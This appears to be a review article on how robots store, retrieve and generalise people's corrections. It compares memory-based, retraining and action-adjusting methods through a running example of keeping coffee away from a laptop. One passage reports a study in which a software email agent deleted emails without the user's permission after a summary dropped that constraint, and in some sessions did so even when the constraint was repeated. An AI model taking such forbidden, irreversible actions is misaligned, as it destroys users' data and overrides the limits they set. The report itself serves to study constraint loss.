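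The reduction in corrections varied a lot between tasks. According to the DROC project page, the robot needed nine fewer corrections to put blue tape into a grey drawer after it had learned to put black scissors into a white one. It needed only one fewer to pick up a spoon after it had learned to pick up a pen. The users knew the system well, and other people might have needed more corrections throughout.

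For plans, Zha and colleagues used pairs of tasks in which a lesson from the first should carry over to the second. For example, someone who wants scissors in the white drawer probably wants all stationery there, and the robot should remember this when it later cleans the table. The comparison system saved whole plans without distilling them. These are the average numbers of corrections in the second task:

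| Subject of the lesson | DROC | Saved plans only |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot can do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A sentence distilled from corrections transferred to later tasks better than an old plan did, though the gains were small in absolute terms and came from only a few scenarios. Even with a preference in memory, the person still had to correct the robot about once every two tasks. Zhang and colleagues have since tested an adaptation of DROC in simulation, alongside their own system, CRAFT.

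### A skillbook from many users

If a robot stores every remark people make about how to open fifty doors, the collection becomes repetitive and even contradictory. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MEMO, which pools corrections from many people and tasks in a shared "skillbook".

When someone interrupts the robot, MEMO's language model rewrites the remark and stores it under the step the robot was attempting, such as OPEN(cabinet). Christie and colleagues' published prompts instruct the model not to store feedback verbatim and to leave out numerical positions. The model can also store a broader lesson under GENERAL. For instance, it might turn "you hit the table while you were moving" into a rule about keeping a safe height above the table. If nobody interrupts a step, MEMO counts it as a success and saves the code as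 a template, with variables in place of the coordinates.

To find entries for a new step, MEMO compares its action and its objects with those of each stored entry:

match = (a × similarity of actions + b × similarity of objects) / (a + b)

The constants a and b set how much each part counts. Suppose they are equal, and the robot is about to carry a glass. If "glass" and "cup" have a similarity of 0.7, an entry about carrying a cup gets a match score of (1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.85. The best-matching entries go into the language model's prompt.

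While the robot is idle, MEMO gathers the entries that share an action and object, and the language model condenses them into a shorter list. The model also receives any code template for the same action and drops remarks that conflict with it. Christie and colleagues reason that good advice should be consistent with code that has worked.

To fill the skillbook, 20 people watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 pieces of feedback. Christie and colleagues then tested the arm on five new tasks, such as pouring from a can and emptying a cabinet. Nobody helped during the simulated tests, but a person could give up to five pieces of feedback per attempt on a real arm.

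| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Feedback per task on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 78% | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without clustering | 42% | 84% | 2.20 |
| Version of DROC | 28% or 40% | 60% | 2.76 |
| No skillbook | about 30% | not tested | not tested |

One version of DROC used the same human feedback but had no general lessons, code templates or clustering. The paper gives two different figures for this version in simulation.

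In simulation, the skillbook helped much more after clustering. On the pouring task, success rose from 40% to 100% because clustering kept the search from retrieving irrelevant entries. On the real arm, success rose from 84% to 88%, a difference of one run out of 25, but the robot also needed less help with the clustered skillbook.

These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from human feedback. One version lacked the whole skillbook and another lacked the clustering, but none kept the code templates without the feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reusing code that had already worked.

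### Loading the whole library

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, which uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write a program for each task. The model turns every correction into a "skill", meaning a written rule or a code pattern, and adds it to a library. Before the model writes the next program, the software loads the entire library into the model's prompt rather than searching it.

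One participant told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". The model turned this correction into an entry called "Guarded Place on Surface", which describes when to use the skill, gives code that lowers the gripper until it senses a force of about 5 newtons, and warns against letting go before contact. The entry covers any held object and surfaces such as tables and trays, although the participant mentioned only a pasta box and a shelf.

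Chen and colleagues first compared corrections from a human expert with corrections from a vision-language model (VLM). Averaged over eight tasks on a real arm, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts after human corrections and 38% after VLM corrections. People noticed problems that the cameras missed, such as a gripper releasing an object too high. Both versions had a library, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory.

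A study with six participants tested whether a robot could reuse corrections from one task in another. Each person first taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table. The robot then had to place a pasta box upright on a shelf. Without further corrections, it failed for all six when its library was empty, but succeeded for four when it had the library from the cup task. When participants could also correct it, the library reduced the average number of requests for help from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial, and three people didn't have to correct it at all.

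The four successes included all three people who had given at least two corrections in the cup task, but only one of the three who had given a single correction. Chen and colleagues explain that a grasp sometimes succeeded by luck, so the person had nothing to correct and the library gained no rule for next time. They also deliberately chose two tasks that fail in similar ways, so the study doesn't show whether a correction helps in a very different task.

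### The laptop rule a week later

None of these papers tests the correction "not over the laptop", but their designs suggest what the robot would still have in memory a week later. None of them stores the person's exact words as the entry.

| | DROC | MEMO | ARCHITECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored entry | Distilled sentence or skill setting | Reworded remark, general lesson or code template | Rule, often with example code |
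| How the robot finds it | Task category, then appearance of the object | Similarity of action and objects | Loads every entry |
| As the store grows | Adds more entries | Condenses related entries | Prompt gets longer |

In DROC, the result depends on how the model first classifies this remark, which fits neither category well because it concerns the route between two places. If the model treats it as a matter for the plan, it might store "The user does not want drinks carried over the laptop" as a user preference, which would be available in every later task. But the planner only writes steps such as "Pick up the cup", and separate code chooses the path, so the preference would affect the motion only if the planner included it in the wording of a step.

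If the model treats the remark as a correction to a skill, it might store a path or a lifting height under "bring the coffee". A week later, the robot could retrieve this when bringing tea, but would probably miss it when watering a plant on the same desk, because that task belongs to a different category.

MEMO might file "go around the laptop" under MOVE(cup). The entry is then easy to find when the robot moves a cup or a glass, but harder when it moves a vase full of water, because the key names the object in the gripper rather than the one in danger. A second entry under GENERAL, such as "keep liquids away from electronics", would solve this if the model wrote one.

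MEMO's clustering could also delete the rule. The published prompt includes an instruction to keep all dos and don'ts, but the paper describes removing feedback that conflicts with successful code. A step counts as successful if nobody interrupts it. If the robot carries a cup over the laptop while its owner is looking away, the direct route could become part of the code template, and the model could discard the prohibition as a mistake.

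ARCHITECT would probably store an entry about carrying liquids near electronics, with code that locates the laptop and adds points to the path so that it goes around the laptop. Every task's prompt would include this entry, even the prompt for folding a cloth. The difficulty is getting the entry into the library, because in the study with six participants, the robot asked for a correction only when a check of the task's subgoals failed. A cup that crosses a laptop and arrives upright could pass that check. In the general design, the robot also asks at the end of an attempt.

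In all three systems, the entry is text or example code that a language model uses. None of them turns the entry into a keep-out region for a safety filter, so there would be no hard limit around the laptop.

### What happens as the memory grows

Most retrieval problems don't show up when the memory is small. ARCHITECT's participants gave only a few corrections each, and Chen and colleagues didn't test a library with hundreds of entries. Long prompts can make language models less accurate, which is why MEMO retrieves only some entries. The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* describes a related problem in robots. In one test it covers, vision-language-action models (VLAs) with a memory got worse as records of unrelated sessions accumulated.

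Condensing the memory keeps it short but can make it less useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that repeatedly rewrite their lessons in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 puzzles without a memory. After it had rewritten its notes puzzle by puzzle for ten rounds, with the correct solutions available, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it condensed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. In an online shopping task, success with a condensed memory fell from 64% with 8 examples to 20% with 128, which was no better than with no memory.

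Part of the damage came from dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied. If a robot's memory shortened "keep drinks away from the laptop" to "keep away from the laptop", the robot might refuse to hand its owner the charger. MEMO avoids some of this risk because it condenses related entries as a group instead of condensing after every remark. But Christie and colleagues collected only three rounds of feedback, too few to show whether the skillbook would deteriorate over months of use.

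Keeping the original records is a simple safeguard. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which a resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. The robot had to find objects that people had moved, such as a glass that was now beside the bed. In ten homes with a single illness, the robot went to the right room first in 82% of searches when it used a simple list of every room where it had seen the object, compared with 76% and 77% for two memories that kept only written summaries. With a language model that could read the full history, the figure was 85%, and adding summaries made no measurable difference.

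In three homes where the illness returned, the robots that had kept their sightings did better than they had the first time. Those with only summaries showed no consistent improvement. The summaries recorded where the objects had gone, but not that anyone was ill. This experiment concerned objects rather than corrections, but summarizing a correction can remove its context in the same way. If the person objected because a borrowed laptop was on the table, a note with only "avoid the laptop" won't help the robot decide what to do after the laptop's owner has collected it.

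The original remarks would take up little space, since even the complete record of sightings came to less than 75 kilobytes a day. The robot could store each remark with a description of the scene and use the distilled rule to find it quickly. It would still need a way to retire old rules, such as the one Wang and colleagues built into CarryOn.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

The results for DROC, MEMO and ARCHITECT measure whether the robot completed a task or how often someone had to correct it, and neither directly measures whether the robot kept a constraint. If the robot carries a cup over a laptop to reach the cup's owner, the task still counts as a success, and if the owner isn't watching, no correction is recorded. DROC's tests of user preferences come closest to measuring whether constraints were kept, but they counted corrections rather than violations. CarryOn did reduce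 violations, from 52.6% to 6.1% of test runs, but through a filter that keeps the gripper and its load away from obstacles, not through its memory.

More direct evidence comes from software agents without robot bodies. When a conversation grows too long for a language model, the software often replaces it with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user agreed. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the constraint. The agent was still working on its task, so a test that measured only task success could have missed the problem.

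Across three kinds of task, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a much higher 81% for 269 constraints from real coding sessions. These included descriptions of what the agent should build, which it can often recover from its own unfinished work. The summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what not to do as they were to drop these descriptions. "Not over the laptop" is the second kind of instruction, since a delivered cup doesn't show the route it took.

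Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that storing constraints in a list separate from the summary helped a great deal. The list preserved over 90% of the constraints, and agents followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. A robot could similarly store prohibitions separately from advice about grasping and pouring, so that condensing one doesn't erase the other.

But an agent can still violate a constraint that is in its prompt. When the user repeated the instruction not to delete anything, the email agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Robots can also fail to follow a retrieved memory. In *A Pragmatist Robot* (2025), a robot had to put a tennis ball into a box with a mug in the way. It retrieved a lesson about clearing a similar obstruction, but its VLM assessed the mug as irrelevant and overrode the lesson, and the attempt failed.

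## Can a correction change a learned robot policy itself?

A correction stored as text or code protects the laptop only if the part of the robot that chooses its movements follows that correction. In many recent robots, that part is a learned policy, a neural network trained on recorded movements, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA). A learned policy has no cost formula to edit, but a correction can still change what the robot does in three ways. Further training can change the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Software can also change the instruction the policy reads or the actions it outputs, without changing the weights.

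Only retraining changes the policy itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes feedback that improves a single attempt from feedback that permanently changes a model's weights.

### Retraining the network that moves the arm

OLAF, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early system of this kind. In their example, a robot has to put a can of tomato sauce into a basket but moves to the right of the can. The user stops it and types that it should move left. GPT-4 receives the positions of the arm and the can as numbers, along with a list of small movements, and picks the movement that best fits the correction. OLAF adds that movement to every action the robot took just before the stop. It then retrains the policy on the original demonstrations and the edited recordings, treating the edited actions as correct.

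Retraining links the correction to what the cameras showed. If a person said "move to the left" because the can was on the left, the policy can learn to move towards the can wherever it is, instead of always moving left.

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 20.0%, and their tables show that they mean percentage points. These are the averages for four simulated tasks in which people gave only typed remarks:

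| What the policy was retrained on | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own attempts, unedited | 46.0% |
| Attempts edited by GPT-4 without a remark | 55.4% |
| Attempts edited using short remarks | 57.4% |
| Attempts edited using detailed remarks | 63.8% |

Detailed remarks therefore added 17.8 points, but GPT-4 produced slightly more than half of that gain without any human feedback. The unedited version was also a weak baseline, because it learned to imitate the robot's mistakes. In another test, where people could also take control of the arm, Liu and colleagues added OLAF to Sirius, a method that already gives less weight to the moments before a person steps in. This raised average success only from 87.4% to 88.3%.

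If a user says "not over the laptop", OLAF might add a leftward movement to the last second or two before the stop. The retrained policy would then tend to move left in similar scenes. This training doesn't ensure that the policy associates the detour with the laptop rather than, say, the edge of the table.

### Retraining the layer that gives the commands

In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi and colleagues split the policy into two networks. The upper one takes camera images and outputs a short command every four seconds, such as "pick up the bag". The lower one moves the robot's two arms to carry it out. When a person speaks, their words replace the upper network's command. The software saves the words with the images and later retrains the upper network on them, without changing the lower one.

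The robot packed bags, prepared trail mix and cleaned plates, with 20 attempts per evaluation. Live corrections raised success at the different stages of these tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, with nobody speaking, success was 15 to 45 points higher than at the start. (These gains appear in the paper's introduction as "from 15% to 50%" and "from 15% to 45%", which could be mistaken for before-and-after success rates.) The retrained upper network also issued corrections itself, such as an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying again.

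This works only if the lower network can carry out the command, so the operators recorded demonstrations of the corrections they expected to need. If nobody has demonstrated a detour around a laptop, retraining can get the upper network to issue "not over the laptop" at the right time, but the lower network still won't be able to follow it. The four-second interval is also a problem, because an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 80 centimetres between commands, more than enough to cross a laptop.

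The company Physical Intelligence has since applied this approach to a much more capable VLA. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person can talk the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The team then trained an upper layer on those instructions. On five tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with live coaching, although nobody had demonstrated these tasks by controlling the arms.

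The coaching consisted of steps to carry out, such as "open the air fryer", so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot can learn what to avoid. π0.7's training data also include failed attempts, in which people labelled the segments that contained mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies "Mistake: false". This part of the training might help the robot learn what to avoid. Engineers could label passing over the laptop as a mistake in the same way, though Ai and colleagues did not test this with users' corrections.

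### Changing the instruction

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from Physical Intelligence, uses a vision-language model (VLM) as its upper layer. The VLM reads the person's request, any later remarks and the camera images, then writes a short command for a VLA. It does this every second and whenever someone speaks. If the robot picks up a bowl to throw it away and the person says "that's not trash", the robot puts it back.

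To train the upper layer, the researchers gave another VLM recorded steps, such as picking up lettuce, and had it invent remarks that could have led to them. The robot trained with these remarks followed requests to leave out ingredients or clear away only the rubbish, while the version trained without them ignored some corrections and put pickles in a sandwich despite being told not to.

A remark affects the robot only during the current task. Once the robot has complied with "leave it alone", the person can signal that it may resume its previous command. The paper doesn't describe saving remarks for later tasks or retraining the robot on them, so someone with a pickle allergy would have to mention it again for the next sandwich.

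Hi Robot can obey a ban on pickles by skipping a step. A ban on carrying coffee over the laptop is harder to obey because the robot still has to deliver the coffee, and the lower layer chooses the path. The upper layer would have to break the detour down into commands such as "move the right arm to the left" and issue them in time.

Instructions may also have little effect on what a policy does. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions, and it still succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually infer the task from the image. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that all the VLAs it tested performed well on familiar tasks without instructions. When given an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, they tended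 to do the task they had learned there.

Changing the instruction sometimes changes the robot's behaviour, but not always as intended. In tests reported in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions led a VLA to perform other tasks from its training, even when these did not satisfy the request. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), negated instructions sharply reduced success for some models and tasks but had little effect on others.

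Newer models are better at following unusual instructions. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the opposite of what its training data showed. It did much better than the company's earlier models. This is encouraging for corrections that conflict with a robot's trained behavior, although the instruction again specified what to do rather than what to avoid.

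*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* searches automatically for better wordings of an instruction. It scores each wording by how much it improves the robot's performance over the original, and it keeps the original in unfamiliar situations where rewording might do harm. If performance is measured only by whether the coffee is delivered, a wording that also keeps the cup away from the laptop scores no higher.

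Corrections also tend to come after the robot has started moving, which can leave it in a position its training did not cover. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by giving robots the wrong task and correcting the instruction shortly afterwards. One policy completed the right task in 7% of attempts. When the robot retraced its movements before following the new instruction, success rose to 91%.

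However, the robot retraces its movements with its gripper open. That is harmless if it hasn't picked anything up, but a robot holding coffee over a laptop would drop the cup.

### Adjusting the actions

CorrectVLA, the system by Kwon and colleagues that adds a brief shift to a VLA's movements, changes neither the weights nor the instruction. To find out which failures a sentence could fix in this way, they examined two VLAs on simulated tasks outside their training. One person sorted the instructions that led to failures into four groups:

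| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands a position, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Goes to the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but misjudges distance or force | 23% | 22% |
| Completes the first step but abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

CorrectVLA can fix only errors of distance or force. A language model converts the person's sentence into a shift with a direction, a size and a time window. The size depends on the wording, so that, for example, "slightly" means 30% to 50% of the largest step the controller allows, and "much" means 80% to 100%. The shift builds up and then fades within the window, after which the VLA continues without help.

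On tasks the VLA was trained on, replaying the corrections after failures led to success in 65 of 139 cases and raised the overall success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On other tasks, it led to success in 33 of 328 cases and raised the rate from 27.1% to 34.4%. The researchers did not test retries without a correction, so some of the successful retries might have succeeded without one.

The results were stronger on a real arm. After the researchers moved its base, the robot picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 attempts without corrections and in all 30 with them, in each of two conditions. With a new object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot never managed to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without a correction, because the VLA could not complete the sequence of steps. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so other people's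 corrections might work less well.

A correction can also break attempts that would have succeeded. In a microwave task, the researchers replayed one correction on all 50 attempts. It fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail. CorrectVLA therefore needs a way to detect when a correction is necessary. The simulation avoided this problem by replaying corrections only after failures.

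The method is a poor fit for "not over the laptop" because it ties the shift to a time instead of an object. Suppose the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and the correction shifts it sideways between one and two seconds into the motion. If someone moves the laptop 20 centimetres further along the path, the arm reaches it a second later, just as the shift ends.

*OopsieRecover* also works on the output but ties its corrections to objects. A person takes over the arm to show a better motion and explains the problem. A VLM then writes the cost described earlier, which applies only in relevant situations. The software checks that this cost is higher for the robot's behaviour before the takeover than for the person's motion. In later attempts, the VLA proposes several short motions, the software predicts how each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.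 This lets the system compare motions much as a planner does, without retraining the VLA.

In one simulated task, success reached 84% after eight corrections. Retraining the VLA on human takeovers achieved only 28% success, although the paper is inconsistent about how many corrections that took. Retraining helped when the robot started from the same situation as in the correction, but not when objects had moved.

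The test closest to the laptop problem used the correction "avoid colliding with the steam handle", which the system learned from a single takeover. The researchers then steered the simulated arm towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented a collision every time.

### Reacting to a remark without following it

A policy's behaviour can change after a remark even if the policy has not understood it. *RoboThink* tested this with Fast-WAM, a world action model. This type of model is related to the VLA and is built on a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The researchers added a constant error, or drift, to the robot's movements. An AI agent watched the robot and wrote feedback such as "push right, slightly".

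Adding this feedback to the instruction made Fast-WAM worse. Its success rate fell from 9% to 0% under one kind of drift and from 42% to 16% under another. Zhang and colleagues found that it planned the same motions after opposite remarks, so it was reacting to the extra text and not to its meaning. Even a 38-word note with no useful content reduced success from 96% to 51% when there was no drift.

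The researchers then trained the policy to use feedback. They paired the same scene with different remarks, each with its own correct motion, so the policy could not choose the right motion from the images alone. They also sent the feedback only to the part of the network that produces actions, because the feedback disrupted the part that predicts the scene. After this training, the policy moved in nearly the direction described and reversed direction when the remark was reversed. Success under the two kinds of drift rose to 87% and 84%. The same approach raised the success of GR00T N1.7, a VLA, from 2% and 24% to 53% and 70%.

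The training teaches the policy to follow feedback about its motion, but the policy doesn't store any particular correction, so it needs new feedback in the next task. Its input is a standardised description of the drift, not a person's own words. The opposite-remark test is still a useful check for any robot that takes spoken corrections. If "keep left of the laptop" and "keep right of the laptop" produce the same path, the robot isn't following the correction, even if that path is safe.

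*RoboThink* also complicates one of Kwon and colleagues' conclusions. They asked GPT-5 mini to write corrections from videos of failures, and its corrections rescued none of the failed attempts. They took this as a sign that people contribute a sense of size and timing that the model lacks. The newer agents in *RoboThink* estimated the drift well enough to help, but they also received measurements of how far the arm had moved compared with its commands.

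### Better performance and prohibitions

A robot that has learned a better way to grasp a cup can usually try again if it misses, but a prohibition has to hold on every trip. A robot that goes around the laptop 95% of the time will still cross over it about once in 20 trips, and a single spill could ruin the laptop.

After retraining, a robot can take the detour without being reminded or searching a memory. But the methods above train the policy to imitate good actions, which makes bad ones less likely without ruling them out. The robot may also fail to take the detour at a new table, and undoing the change would probably require more training.

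An instruction alone can stop the robot from performing a step if the policy follows it and the software supplies it again in each new task. An instruction gives much weaker control over the path between steps. CorrectVLA's fixed shift can keep the cup off the laptop only while the scene and timing stay nearly the same.

*OopsieRecover* comes closest to enforcing a prohibition, because its cost function refers to the object and applies in new scenes. Still, its ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The system also chooses from a limited set of motions and, like any method that only compares costs, will cross the laptop if every motion in the set does.

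## How far should one correction reach?

A robot that obeys every stored correction can still apply it in too many situations or too few. Zhang and colleagues built CRAFT to study this problem. In their example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table where someone is working, and the person says "Not there." They may want drinks kept away from the laptop, or away from the edge, where an elbow could knock the glass off. Or they may only want that spot free today.

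Each reading of a correction gives it a different reach, and every learning method implies some reach, even if nobody chose it. A memory that retrieves similar past scenes applies the correction to scenes that look much the same, while a rule applies it to every scene that meets the rule's condition, regardless of what other objects are on the table.

### Three readings of "Not there"

Zhang and colleagues give no numbers for this example, but the method CRAFT uses to weigh possible rules is easy to apply to it. Suppose the robot considers three readings and gives each a probability of one third:

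- **Laptop:** keep drinks away from the laptop.
- **Edge:** keep drinks away from the table's edge.
- **One-off:** the spot is wrong in this arrangement only.

A single verdict can be wrong, because people misjudge scenes and camera systems make errors. CRAFT assumes that 5% of verdicts contradict the true rule, so after each verdict the robot multiplies each reading's probability by 0.95 if the reading predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it didn't. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

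All three readings predict the rejection, so the probability of each stays at one third. The robot has learned that the spot was wrong but not why.

By the next delivery, someone has moved the laptop to the middle of the table. The robot puts the glass on the old spot, and this time the person accepts it. The edge reading predicted a rejection. The laptop reading predicted acceptance because the laptop is no longer there, and the one-off reading predicted it because the arrangement has changed:

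laptop: 0.333 × 0.95 = 0.317

edge: 0.333 × 0.05 = 0.017

one-off: 0.333 × 0.95 = 0.317

After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.49 for the laptop reading, 0.03 for the edge reading and 0.49 for the one-off reading. The acceptance almost rules out the edge reading. The other two are tied because the acceptance was equally likely under both, and they would still be tied after ten more acceptances at the old spot.

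To tell these readings apart, the robot needs to know whether the person would accept a glass beside the laptop in its new place, well away from the edge. Only the laptop reading predicts that they would object. The probability of the laptop reading rises to 0.95 if they object, and that of the one-off reading rises to 0.90 if they accept.

The robot has to put water next to a laptop to find out which reading is right. If it keeps water away, it can't tell the two readings apart, and it may avoid the laptop for years because of a remark that applied to one afternoon. CRAFT has the same difficulty because the robot is normally told only whether the action it completed was acceptable, and it gets no feedback if it does nothing. People at home also often accept an action by saying nothing, which is weaker evidence than an explicit yes.

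### Memory for familiar scenes, rules for new ones

CRAFT's method for choosing a reach, the scope ladder, uses three predictors. Each estimates the probability that the person will accept a particular action.

The memory finds the three most similar scenes in which the robot received a verdict on that action and takes a vote weighted by similarity. The rule predictor starts with about 1,800 possible rules per site, such as choosing the leftmost object or a target with nothing close to it, and updates their probabilities as in the glass example. The last predictor is a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that adds up facts about the scene using learned weights. It can learn patterns that none of the rules capture.

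If the robot already has a verdict on an action in a near-identical scene, the memory alone decides. "Near-identical" means that the numbers a vision network produces for the two scenes differ by less than a fixed threshold. In every other scene, the ladder averages the three predictions, using these weights:

weight ∝ starting weight × product of the probabilities the predictor gave to past verdicts

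The starting weights are 0.6 for the rules and 0.2 each for the memory and the learner. If the rules gave each of the last ten verdicts a probability of 0.8 and the memory gave each 0.6, the rules' weight would go from three times the memory's to about 53 times.

These lopsided weights are why near-identical scenes are treated separately. Otherwise, rules that have predicted well in new scenes could overrule a memory of the same scene, even when the camera has misread the scene. If the table looks just as it did when the person said "Not there", the robot doesn't need to infer why they objected.

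The robot then takes the action with the highest probability of acceptance. If that probability is below 0.5, it holds off.

### Results when the rule stays the same

Zhang and colleagues tested the ladder on 150 simulated tabletop sites, each with a hidden rule about which actions were acceptable. The robot faced 40 jobs at each site. In the first four, it was told whether each available action was acceptable. The other 36 were scored, with 1 point for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one and 0 for holding off. In one version every scene was new, and in the other about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene. The researchers also removed the relevant type of rule from the robot's list, so it could approximate the hidden rule but never find it exactly.

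They compared the ladder with a memory that only looks up similar scenes, and with a more cautious memory that holds off when no past scene is close enough. These are the results without questions to the user:

| Method | Score per job, new scenes | Score per job, repeated scenes | Wrong actions per 100 jobs, new | Wrong actions per 100 jobs, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious memory | 0.408 | 0.474 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
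| Similar-scene memory | 0.490 | 0.597 | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4 | 6.9 |

The ladder beat the similar-scene memory by 0.074 points per job in new scenes (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.108) and by 0.052 in repeated ones (0.027 to 0.079), the latter calculated from unrounded scores. Over 36 jobs in new scenes, that means between one and two more acceptable actions and about one fewer wrong action. The gain is modest, but the ladder also did better on two other sets of 150 sites.

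In a separate study of the ladder's parts, the rules and the learner without memory outperformed the similar-scene memory by 0.059 in new scenes but did worse by 0.033 in repeated ones. Adding memory to the weighted average only matched the similar-scene memory in repeated scenes. The ladder outperformed both there because it used memory alone for near-identical cases.

Poor perception lowered scores by more than the ladder raised them. The vision software located objects with a typical error of about 4 centimetres, which can be enough to put a glass on the wrong side of a limit. When Zhang and colleagues gave the version without memory the true facts from the simulator, its score rose by 0.131 in new scenes and 0.112 in repeated ones. Better vision might help these robots more than a better way of choosing how far a correction should reach.

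No person took part in any of these tests. A program supplied yes-or-no verdicts without reasons, so the robot had less to learn from than a person's words would provide. In the 150-site studies, the software chose actions but didn't carry them out.

The ranking also depends on how harmful a mistake is. In new scenes, the ladder averaged 24.7 acceptable and 4.5 wrong actions per site, while the cautious memory averaged 16.9 and 2.2. If a wrong action does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, the cautious memory does better. At ten times, both do worse than a robot that never acts. A spill on a laptop could easily be that bad compared with one successful delivery of water. A ladder designed for such harms would require a probability higher than 0.5 before acting, but nobody has shown how well that works. Zhang and colleagues tried once to study unequal harms,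 but the study failed its own validity check, and they make no safety claim for CRAFT.

### Comparisons with language-model agents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a capable language model could judge a correction's reach well enough without a ladder. They had a simulated robot push objects across a table and compared the ladder with three agents built on gpt-6.1-sol, a language model from 2026. The first, the "frontier agent", could look up past examples and edit its own notes about the rules. The other two were adaptations of DROC and CarryOn. Each method worked through six series of 20 scored jobs. A job counted as accepted only if the push succeeded and the chosen object was acceptable.

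| Method | Accepted jobs out of 120 | Wrong actions started | Optional questions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, first comparison | 96 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Frontier agent | 94 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Ladder, second comparison | 96 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| CarryOn adaptation | 90 | 9 | 17 | 9 |

The ladder completed slightly more jobs and asked fewer questions, while the frontier agent and the CarryOn adaptation started fewer wrong actions. These two agents also failed some jobs because they exceeded the 60-second limit per decision. Without the timeouts, the frontier agent's completion rate would be 83% and the CarryOn adaptation's 81%, compared with 80% for the ladder, although the jobs that timed out may have been harder than average. The ladder's small lead may therefore reflect its speed more than better judgement.

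Which method scores higher also depends on the penalty for asking a question. With no penalty, the frontier agent scores 86 and the ladder 84, counting accepted jobs minus completed wrong actions. The two tie at a penalty of 0.4 points per question, and the ladder scores higher above that.

Six series are too few to establish a winner. The researchers ran the DROC adaptation later, on job assignments they had already used, and compared it with the ladder's earlier results instead of rerunning the ladder. The totals also include jobs after unannounced rule changes, where the ladder accepted fewer jobs than the frontier agent or the CarryOn adaptation.

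The most important limitation for spoken corrections is that DROC and CarryOn, which normally learn from what people say, received only "yes" or "no" here. The comparison therefore shows how these designs handle yes-or-no feedback, but not how they would handle a correction like "not there, it's too close to my laptop". The CarryOn adaptation also ran without CarryOn's collision shielding and recovery skills.

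### Carrying a concern to new objects

A correction that shows the laptop matters doesn't settle whether the phone beside it does too. The GENERALIZE step in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a language model's common sense to decide this. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) take a similar approach but start from demonstrations, not spoken corrections. They point out that a robot shown how to keep coffee away from a laptop may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects".

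GIFT gives a language model the motions a person demonstrated and those a default planner would choose in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. The model describes the intent that explains the difference. When new objects appear, the model matches each one to an object from training that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it irrelevant. The robot then scores its motions with the reward it has already learned, treating the new object as the old one. For example, it could treat a tablet as a laptop from training, without being retrained.

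The stated intent determines which objects count as similar. Modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush when someone is packing art supplies, but not when they are setting aside painting supplies. Methods that compare names or appearances cannot make this distinction, and they tend to match the paintbrush with a toothbrush or a broomstick.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. One task was to carry a mug without passing fluids near water-sensitive things. They measured how often the reward picked the motion a person would prefer from a pair. GIFT did 7% better than the next best method on the mug task and on sweeping paper away from a spill, and 20% better on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. A language model that matched the objects without an inferred intent missed many relevant ones. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured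 packing the clay and storing a valuable phone.

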